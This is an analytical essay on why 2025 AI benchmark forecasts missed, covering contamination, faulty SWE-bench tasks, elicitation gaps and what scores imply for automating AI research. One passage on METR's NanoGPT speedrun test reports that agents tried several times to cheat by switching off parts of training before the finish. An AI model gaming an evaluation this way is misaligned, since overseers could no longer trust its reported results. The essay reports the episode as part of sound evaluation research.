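Here *y* is the outcome and *ŷ* is the forecast, *s* is the true starting score and *ŝ* is the one the forecaster used, and *g* and *ĝ* are the actual and expected growth. The first bracket is the part of the error that comes from the starting value. The second is the part that must come from the other causes.

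### A new way of improving models

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly through larger training runs. *AI in 2025*, a review by the research organisation FAR.AI, traces extensive training for better reasoning back to OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek soon released reasoning models too. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so their scores depend on inference compute as well as training. A curve fitted to earlier models can't include this effect, because those models had hardly been trained to use extra inference compute.

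After such a change, new models keep scoring above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for this with their curve, which 98% of models should stay below. About four of 200 new models should score above it, so if 20 do, the curve is probably out of date. In their data, new models kept scoring above the curve mainly in competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check and training for reasoning works well.

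Hacking challenges are also easy to check, and scores on them rose quickly. Binksmith and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o1 had scored 23% on OpenAI's internal set of professional-level challenges, o3 58%, and Deep Research, an OpenAI agent, 70%. Nobody had yet published a Cybench score for o3, but these results suggested the survey's forecast for Cybench was too low.

Reasoning models can't explain every miss, though. The curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted mostly to older models underestimated performance on Cybench but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, possibly because the best public scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified already made models write tests and retry failed fixes. The older models in the data would then have been using a lot of inference compute, so the curve would already have included part of the gain from reasoning.

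### The effort that testers put in

A forecaster who starts from a score achieved with a simple scaffold and is graded on a carefully tuned run will seem to have underestimated progress. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and about 62.2% in a carefully tuned run.

Other models show similar gaps. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 23% with one public scaffold and 33.2% with another. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model, but the model scored only 33% with Epoch AI's tools. Some models did badly in Epoch AI's runs because they often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt whether or not they could have fixed the bug.

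The gap between set-ups seems to have narrowed since. *AI in 2025* gives a SWE-bench score of 74% for Claude Opus 4.5, the same model whose 80.9% resolved the survey's question. If both figures refer to the Verified tasks, the scores from the two set-ups differ by 0.4 log-odds units, compared with 1.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is still a difference of about seven percentage points, as large as the survey's error on this benchmark.

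To measure how much of a year's progress came from better elicitation, a tester needs to run both the old and the new model in both the old and the new set-up. Comparing the set-ups on one model shows only that elicitation matters. If the old model in the new set-up does nearly as well as the new model, most of the apparent progress came from the change in set-up. Public leaderboards rarely allow this comparison, because testers tend to run each new model in the newest scaffold without rerunning older models in it.

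### Training for a popular benchmark

Companies advertise new models with scores on a few well-known benchmarks, so they have a reason to train specifically for those. They can do this without using the test problems, for example by generating thousands of similar bugs for a model to fix. The score then rises faster than the model's general ability.

If a company optimized a model for a popular benchmark, the model should score higher on it than its other results predict. Ho and colleagues found this pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. A company that is especially good at training models to code would produce the same pattern, so the comparison should include coding benchmarks that nobody advertises.

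SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with longer tasks, shows how difficult it is to isolate this cause. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is 2.6 log-odds units, more than two and a half times what SWE-bench Verified gained in all of 2025 from its best eligible starting score of 62%. Companies may have trained for the new benchmark once it became popular, but better models, better scaffolds and memorised answers could all produce the same rise, and the scores alone don't separate these causes.

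### Faulty tasks and what the audits examined

SWE-bench tasks come from real changes to public code, and the benchmark grades AI systems with the tests that programmers wrote for those changes. Some of these tests check for requirements that aren't in the task description. In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name. An agent can fix the problem correctly and still fail because it chose another name. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.

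Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find faulty tasks, OpenAI took the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They judged 59.4% to be seriously flawed. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and found 14 invalid.

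OpenAI ran an automatic filter over all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks and flagged 286 for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken. A separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | How the auditors chose them | Judged faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, SWE-bench Verified | 40 | From 85 that five leading systems all failed | 35% | 5–10% (estimate) |
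| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 | Not solved consistently by o3 | 59.4% | At least 16% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | 286 | Flagged by an automatic filter | 70% or 87% | 27% or 34% |

The percentages in the fourth column can't be compared with each other or applied to a typical task, because each describes a different selection of suspicious tasks. The last column is closer to a fair comparison, but the auditors mostly assumed that the tasks they didn't review were sound. Brand and Denain went slightly further by applying their error rate to all the unsolved problems, which gave 6%, and then to problems that only one or two of the five systems had solved, which gave 10%.

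Even so, the two estimates for SWE-bench Verified differ by a factor of about two. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 40 problems drawn from 85, the standard error on the 35% is five or six points, and a sample would be unlikely to give 35% if the true rate were 59%. The samples overlapped only partly, but the more likely reason is that the reviewers applied different standards. That would be a little surprising, since Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict.

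The 82 problems that OpenAI found flawed in SWE-bench Verified were not all impossible. If they had been, no model could have scored above 83.6%, which would have explained why the frontier stopped at 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and Epoch AI found that the models it had run had together solved 87% of the benchmark. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. At that score the model failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82.

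SWE-bench Pro has the same puzzle. If its 249 broken tasks were all impossible, the ceiling would be 66%, yet the best score was 80.3%. This is partly because some tests accept incomplete fixes, which raises scores. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the best system passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks that were broken in some other way. Subtracting the error rate from 100% therefore doesn't give a reliable ceiling. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after the July audit.

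### Test problems in the training data

A model can pass a test that checks for a function name the problem doesn't mention by guessing the name or by having seen the original fix in training. SWE-bench Verified problems are especially likely to have fixes that appeared in training data. Brand and Denain point out that all the problems come from 12 popular public projects, nearly half come from the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier.

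OpenAI first noticed the effect in its own model. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models for remembered details, with 15 turns per task to try different prompts. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so given only the task's ID.

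This proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. To measure that, testers need to compare scores on old tasks with scores on equally hard tasks published after a model's training data ended. If memory raised the model's score on the old tasks, it should score lower on the new ones.

Fresh tasks are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues used a second benchmark to adjust for difficulty. They took scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and on MATH-500, an older set of problems that was public before any of the models came out. For model *i*, with scores *y* on AIME and *m* on MATH-500, they fitted

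$$\ell(y_i) = \alpha + \beta\,\ell(m_i) + \gamma\,P_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*P* is 1 if the company released the model after the competition and 0 if before, and *ε* is the remaining error. Earlier models cannot have seen the AIME problems in training. If later ones had memorised them, they would do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ would be positive.

With 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), so Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of contamination but could not rule out a modest effect. Even a significant result could have had another cause. More of the later models were reasoning models, and if training for reasoning helps more on the harder of the two tests, γ would be positive without any memorised answers.

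Nobody can settle the question for SWE-bench Verified from its existing tasks, because all of them are old. Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's score, partly because another Claude model rated how likely each fix was to have been memorised. An outside test on new bugs would be more convincing. *How good is Mythos?* finds the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, but only a month or two ahead on average on many other benchmarks. It also notes possible memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. The difference between these leads is too small to show which explanation is right.

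### Release dates and luck

Frontier scores rise in steps, when companies release models. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February, and Mythos Preview reached 93.9% a few months later. A forecast of 88% was seven points too high at the end of December and would have been six points too low by early summer, though the forecaster's view of AI progress could have been the same in both cases.

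A grader should look at dates as well as scores. If the frontier passed the forecast level within one typical release gap of the forecast date, the miss is weak evidence about the underlying trend. The same applies when a forecast comes true only because a company moved a release forward by two weeks.

Chance affects a score less on a larger benchmark. A score of 80.9% on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with about six points for the Cybench result. Both standard errors are far smaller than the forecast misses.

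### What the forecasters were thinking

A few dozen respondents to the AI Digest survey explained their forecasts in writing. Epoch AI read these explanations and found two likely reasons for the low forecasts on Cybench. Many respondents argued that the tasks were very hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Many also expected companies to withhold high scores, since a model that does well on Cybench might also help with real attacks and attract scrutiny.

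The second argument is that a forecaster could have been right about how fast models would improve and wrong only about what companies would publish. Someone who expected 80% if a leading company published its result, and 50% if none did, might reasonably have answered about 65%. Anthropic then published the score that settled the question.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents gave nearly the opposite arguments. They thought that reasoning models were well suited to coding and that companies were training hard for the benchmark. Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model, and some people's job was to raise the score. Respondents also expected the score, already at 72%, to climb quickly to about 90%, where they thought the benchmark would saturate. Epoch AI thinks all these arguments were broadly right and finds it "slightly puzzling" that the score did not get closer to 90%.

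The respondents with the highest forecasts on RE-Bench (1.2 or more) also cited reasoning models and heavy optimisation. The outcome was 1.13. They were right about the direction of progress, but their arguments evidently weren't enough to predict how far it would go in a year.

The announcement of o3 moved the median forecast for FrontierMath from far too low to about ten points too high. It appeared to raise the best score from 2% to 24% within weeks, a gain of 2.7 log-odds units. The rise from 24% to 40.7% was only 0.8 units and took a year. A jump caused by a new method and a large computing budget may not happen again soon, and people who treated it as the new rate of progress would have expected far too much.

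Epoch AI's reviewer made this mistake too, along with another. About a quarter of the FrontierMath problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. He thought even 75% was possible by the end of 2025, assuming that models would solve most of the undergraduate and graduate problems. But the levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems are hard for AI, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the full mathematics.

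Written reasons are useful evidence, but only about a tenth of the respondents gave any, and people don't always know what influenced their estimate. On OSWorld, for example, cautious respondents argued that models were bad at interpreting images, but much of the benchmark turned out not to need the graphical interface. That explains why their argument failed, though they might have given a low forecast even without that argument.

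### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

The median forecast of 62% implies growth of 1.11 log-odds units from the survey's starting score of 35%. The same growth from the 45% that testers had already measured would give 71%. The wrong starting score therefore accounts for nine points of the 20-point miss, if respondents would have expected the same growth from the higher score. This is the best-supported explanation because the 45% score already existed and respondents did not have it.

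Eleven points of the miss remain. Many of the written explanations made the error of not extrapolating the trend, but this was probably not a large part of the miss, because Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate it and their curve gave only 66%. The three people who answered the same question on Metaculus jointly estimated 62.3% in February 2025, almost identical to the survey's median. This is weak evidence of a shared cause, since Metaculus had copied the question from the survey.

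Reasoning models better explain why Cybench scores rose more than expected, since they greatly raised scores on OpenAI's own hacking challenges within months. But the same models produced the SWE-bench Verified scores, which rose less than expected, so respondents must have allowed for them there but not on Cybench. This may be because most respondents answered after o3's announcement, which included scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath but not for Cybench or OSWorld. They may have overestimated progress on benchmarks where they had just seen a jump and underestimated it where the jump was still to come. This explanation fits four of the five benchmarks, but it's a guess made after the outcomes were known.

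Another possible explanation is that respondents expected companies to withhold scores. They said so and were wrong, but nobody knows how many points of the miss this explains. Better elicitation is also a plausible explanation, since testers had put little effort into Cybench by early 2025. Running an old model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the set-up that produced the 82% would test this.

### Why the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high

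Using the wrong starting value could have pushed this forecast either up or down. Respondents who started from o3's 71.7%, which the organisers did not count, and forecast 88% expected growth of 1.06 log-odds units. The same growth from 62%, the best eligible score, leads to 82.5%, so the starting value would explain most of the miss. The best eligible score was still 70% in May 2025, which supports this explanation. But others started from 55%, because the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. If they forecast 88%, the same growth from 62% would have given 91%, which was further off. Comparing forecasts from people who saw the old and new reference scores would show which group affected the overall forecast more.

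A ceiling below 100% explains at most part of the miss. Mythos Preview's 93.9% rules out a ceiling near 80%, unless the model had memorized many of the answers. With a ceiling of 94%, the growth respondents expected would have led to 84% or 85%, which removes three or four of the seven points. If respondents also started from 71.7%, correcting both errors gives just under 80%, slightly below the outcome. Together, the two plausible corrections can explain more than the whole error, which is a good reason not to be confident in either.

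The timing of releases is also a likely reason for the miss. From December 2024 to spring 2026, the best score rose by about 1.7 log-odds units a year. Reaching the forecast 88% from the eligible starting score required a rise of 1.5 units. Progress over the longer period was therefore at least as fast as the median respondent expected, although memorised answers may have inflated the latest score. OpenAI had cited the slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months as a reason to suspect the benchmark. The benchmark did have faults, but they did not prevent the next large rise.

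Contamination and training for the benchmark both raise scores, so neither can directly explain a score below the forecasts. Respondents may have expected too much from such training, but no one has measured its effect separately. The few forecasters on Metaculus predicted a score slightly below the actual one, so not every group was too optimistic. Epoch AI suggests that the miss could be partly chance and doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of it.

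### Do forecasters usually expect too little?

In the best-known misses, forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH in 2021, on the mathematical olympiad in 2022 and on time horizons in early 2026. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was too low on four of five benchmarks. But it was nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and if medians were equally likely to be too high or too low and the questions were independent, at least four of five would still be too low 19% of the time.

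Some forecasts were also clearly too high. The survey, the fitted curve and *AI 2027* all overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. People who answered after o3 overestimated progress on FrontierMath, and Kokotajlo and Larsen of the AI Futures Project overestimated it on RE-Bench.

New training methods, better elicitation and memorised answers mostly make forecasts too low. Forecasts are too high when they ignore a benchmark's ceiling or start from the score of an unusually expensive or ineligible run. The causes of low forecasts are likely to matter more when a benchmark is new and scores are low, and the causes of high forecasts when scores are already high or a company has just announced an exceptional result.

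Adding half a log-odds unit to every 2025 median would have reduced the average error on the four percentage-scored benchmarks from about 10 points to 8. The Cybench and OSWorld forecasts would have improved, with OSWorld almost exact. But the FrontierMath forecast, which was nearly perfect, would have been 12 points too high, and the error on SWE-bench Verified would have grown from seven points to more than 11.

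## What a predicted score says about automating AI research

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score exactly and still be wrong about when AI will take over AI research. For that to happen, a model that does well on a benchmark has to do about as well on the tasks researchers actually face. It has to save them time even after they have explained the work and checked the result. The saved time has to speed up research as a whole, including the part that depends on computing power. Before a company could do without its researchers, AI would also have to take over the rest of their work, such as deciding which ideas to pursue.

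### What forecasters would learn from a high score

The pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also tested how much a good benchmark result would change people's expectations. METR ran the study in 2025 with the Forecasting Research Institute and reports that 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters took part. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. A company that doubles its compute and makes its methods twice as efficient has four times as much effective compute.

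The participants then answered again, supposing that AI had achieved certain results. When they supposed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%. Supposing a score above human level on RE-Bench made little difference to either group, because many participants already expected one by 2027.

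Probability theory limits how much an expected result can change a forecast. If *A* is the acceleration and *E* the result, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(A)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E)} \le \frac{1}{P(E)}$$

Someone who is already 90% sure of a high RE-Bench score can raise an 8% forecast to at most 8.9% once that score is achieved. A forecaster can go from 8% to 18% only if they gave the score a 44% chance or less. This is only a rough guide, because the pilot's figures are medians from different people, but it explains why success on month-long projects mattered more to the superforecasters.

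Participants also doubted that RE-Bench measures the right skills. One wrote that it leaves out novelty and open-ended planning. Another expected companies to train for the test, even if unintentionally, and so reach a high score without gaining broader skills. With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have come out differently.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

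The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 allowed for some of these doubts in how it used RE-Bench. One of its two methods forecast when AI would saturate the benchmark, then added the time needed to get from there to a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies.

The model divided that remaining distance into gaps. RE-Bench tasks take hours, use small amounts of code and give the agent a score to improve. A superhuman coder would have to complete much longer projects, work in large codebases and manage without such clear feedback. It would also need the specialised skills of a leading AI company and have to be fast and cheap enough to use widely. The authors estimated how many months of progress each gap would take. In simplified form,

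$$T_{\text{coder}} = T_{\text{RE-Bench}} + \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{v}$$

where the *g* terms are the gaps, measured in months at the normal rate of progress, and *v* is the average speed of progress relative to that rate. If AI itself speeds up the research, *v* is above 1 and the gaps close sooner.

Suppose RE-Bench saturates in mid-2026 and the gaps add up to 24 months. A three-month error in the saturation date moves the final date by three months, but if every gap is really twice as large, the final date moves by two years. A good forecast of RE-Bench scores therefore tests the part of the model that affects the final date less. The gap estimates depended much more on judgement, and no benchmark had measured the gaps.

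The model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to be missing something. He wrote in August 2026 that the later date now looked more accurate.

### What the authors have changed

The group's next model, released around the start of 2026, used METR's time horizon instead of RE-Bench to predict an "automated coder", a milestone slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. The group still had to decide how long a horizon would be enough.

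In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the reasons were new data, including a shorter doubling time. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone would move the date about six months earlier. Scores could neither confirm nor refute this change, because it was a change in what he thought a score would mean.

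By August the authors considered this a serious weakness. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift in coding. In their simplest version, the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/D}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift *u*₀ of 2, a doubling time *D* of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount by which uplift exceeds the baseline of 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because doublings get faster as AI takes over more of the coding.

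This approach has a clearer endpoint, but its starting point, the current uplift, is less certain. A METR trial found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a current uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.04 gives April 2030.

Both measurements are probably biased, in opposite directions. In its February 2026 progress report, METR explained that developers kept some work out of its trials because they expected AI to speed it up. Many also had agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measured their output well. Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked people by what factor AI had raised the value of their work, and the answers were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's staff gave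 the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated their gains before.

### Unclear goals and judgement

In a benchmark task, someone else has already chosen the goal. In real workplaces, Lee points out, it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change during a project, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good.

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that needed judgement in METR's November 2026 tests, and models lagged on these while they kept improving on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

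METR's staff design evaluations as part of their everyday research, so they were well placed to judge the designs. But a score of zero doesn't measure how fast models are improving, because a model could go from hopeless to almost useful while still scoring zero. METR had tried to avoid this problem in RE-Bench by giving it a low floor.

The way companies train models probably explains the difference between the two kinds of task. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well if a program can check each attempt. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. If this is the main cause, forecasts based on coding scores will overestimate progress on judgement as long as companies lack a way to train it.

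*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested the whole research process in two case studies. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

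This is a harder test than reproducing a paper, because a published paper describes the method that worked. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and researchers may be strict judges of someone else's answer to their own question. But the outcome fits METR's results well, since the agents could write and run the code but didn't produce research that experts accepted.

However, Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, the skill of predicting which experiments and ideas will work. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. A model might therefore be good at judging between experiments that others have proposed and still be poor at proposing a useful one.

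### What it costs to improve something

RE-Bench compares people and agents given equal working time. A company deciding whether to use an agent also has to consider the cost, including computing power for experiments. METR's "expenditure horizon" measures this directly, as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

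The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each further one percent speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

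METR then gave six models the record version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 should buy a speedup of about 4%. Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while all the human work on the project cost about $250,000.

The human costs are very uncertain, and the published figures are hard to reconcile. Going from 45 minutes to under two is a 33-fold speedup, or about 350 improvements of one percent. At $2,500 each, these would have cost almost $900,000 instead of $250,000, though early improvements may have been much cheaper than recent ones. If METR has overestimated the human cost of recent improvements, the true expenditure horizons are even lower.

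The agents also started from code that people had already spent two years optimising, so the easiest improvements were gone. This makes the contest a fair comparison with work at a leading AI company, where the code is also highly optimised. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that most were small changes to settings. The agents tried several times to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

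METR hadn't tested the newest models, such as Opus 5. More importantly, it tested agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. A person who knows when to hand over a task and when to stop an agent might do better than the person or the agent could alone.

### Success rates inside AI companies

Two companies have now published how well their agents do on real internal work, so we can compare the benchmark trend with the work it is supposed to predict. In OpenAI's November 2026 report, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single average would hide how much success varied with the type of work.

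In November, Naam used these company data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading. He estimates that the 80% horizon is 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too long.

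Part of this gap exists because METR times people with general programming skills, while someone who knows a company's code may finish the same task up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied, the factor of 33 would fall to about three. Naam knows of this difference and considers the remaining gap important.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. The strongest part of Naam's case is therefore his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon is falling further behind both METR's trend and *AI 2027*.

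OpenAI's overall success rates for March and October give a more mixed picture. A logistic curve through the rates for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, placed at the midpoints of those ranges, gives these rough horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

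AI performance on real work has improved almost as fast as on METR's benchmark when measured at 50% success, but it has barely improved at 80%. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours and because progress on long tasks can lower them, as it can with METR's own curve. Still, the same data can support either Naam or the people he criticises, depending on the success rate they choose.

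The success rate an agent needs depends on how serious a failure would be. Even 80% may be far too low when a failure could break a large training run. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if a researcher can see within a minute that a result is wrong.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find their agents useful despite the failures. When the company asked what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without agents, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can do little real research work.

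The agents are also expensive. In October, the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, which would pay for 16 hours of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models.

### Tasks that an agent can check for itself

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thinks a single time horizon hides the most important difference between tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he separates software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources from the rest. On these easily verified tasks, an agent can write its own tests and keep improving its work until they pass.

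When tasks are easy to check, companies can train models on them more effectively, and the models can use the same checks while they work. Greenblatt estimated that, by March 2026, the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, provided they needed few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, whereas he had expected a factor of only four. He thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

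He based this partly on his own trials. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work with little human help, although the code quality was low. He also gave them an AI research task that was easy to check but where people had already found most of the improvements, and they made only between a few days and slightly more than a week of progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments, much like the agents on the NanoGPT speedrun.

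Most AI research is not easy to verify in this sense. Improving a full-scale training run may require an expensive experiment, and designing or interpreting an experiment takes judgement. Greenblatt thinks agents' judgement has been improving much more slowly than their general abilities. Easily verified work includes speeding up a well-specified experiment, building internal tools and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. If AI became extremely good at only these tasks, he would expect research to speed up moderately until something else became the bottleneck.

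Even so, he almost doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to slightly under 30%. He had not expected such strong performance so soon. He also thinks much current progress comes from fairly ordinary research, in which very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could achieve a lot. In his view, scores on checkable tasks should raise expectations of automation somewhat, but a score far above human level would not mean the rest of AI research had been automated.

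### From faster researchers to faster progress

Suppose coding takes a share *p* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast. If nothing else changes, the researcher's total speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A researcher who spends half their time coding becomes about 1.8 times as productive if coding gets eight times as fast, and only twice as productive if coding becomes instant. Eightfold is a useful example because Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

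The amount of code doesn't translate directly into *s*. Kwa points out that if the work besides coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double total code output when coding takes half the time. An eightfold rise must mean either that researchers now use more code for each piece of research or that the other work is less of a bottleneck than the formula assumes. Others at METR disagree with parts of Kwa's analysis.

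Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, expects benchmark scores to keep rising quickly while full automation takes much longer, perhaps decades. He argues that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to specify and check. People's jobs also depend on abilities that hardly anyone thinks to test because almost everyone has them, such as keeping track of a situation over months. Computing power may also limit AI research more than people's time does, because researchers learn from experiments, and a company with a fixed supply of chips can't run ten times as many experiments just because it has ten times as many researchers.

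Suppose the speed of AI progress is proportional to √(*LC*), where *L* is labour and *C* is experimental compute. If compute stays fixed, making every researcher 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. To speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, AI would have to make researchers almost three times as productive. If labour and compute can't replace each other at all, making researchers more productive eventually stops speeding up progress.

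Greenblatt accepts that compute limits current research, but he thinks AI vastly better than people at checkable tasks might get around the limit by learning from huge numbers of very small experiments. Neither he nor Erdil can settle this with benchmark scores. The most direct evidence is whether AI progress has sped up at companies that use AI heavily.

### Has AI research already sped up?

METR looked for that evidence inside Anthropic. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary, describes an investigation from 12 August to 29 October 2026 in which METR's staff interviewed employees and examined training data, computing budgets and the benchmark results of unreleased models.

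凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the method matters at least as much as the sampling error.

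METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 combines the 1.9 with METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

If AI caused half of the acceleration, the result would be about 1.45. If the total acceleration were only 1.1, AI's contribution would be below 10% whatever its share. METR described the 80% figure as very uncertain.

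Outsiders can't check that guess properly, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. He also notes that Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors, which would make its progress look faster than progress at the frontier. METR had access to better data, but Anthropic withheld the evidence that would show whether the economists are wrong.

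The study also depends on benchmarks, and most of those in Anthropic's index have clear goals and checkable answers. It can show that models are improving on such tests faster than before, but not that their research judgement is improving at the same rate. The index would also have risen faster if Anthropic had simply begun to train more heavily for checkable tasks.

According to thezvi, Cotra read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether it had depends heavily on the comparison period. The threshold was twice the average pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR's baseline begins in March 2024, just before the frontier's pace roughly doubled. If the pace of Anthropic's index also roughly doubled then, its recent pace would be almost four times its pace before April 2024. This would exceed the threefold acceleration in the 2025 pilot,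 but the pilot's question requires two full years at that pace, and growth in index points is only a proxy for growth in effective compute.

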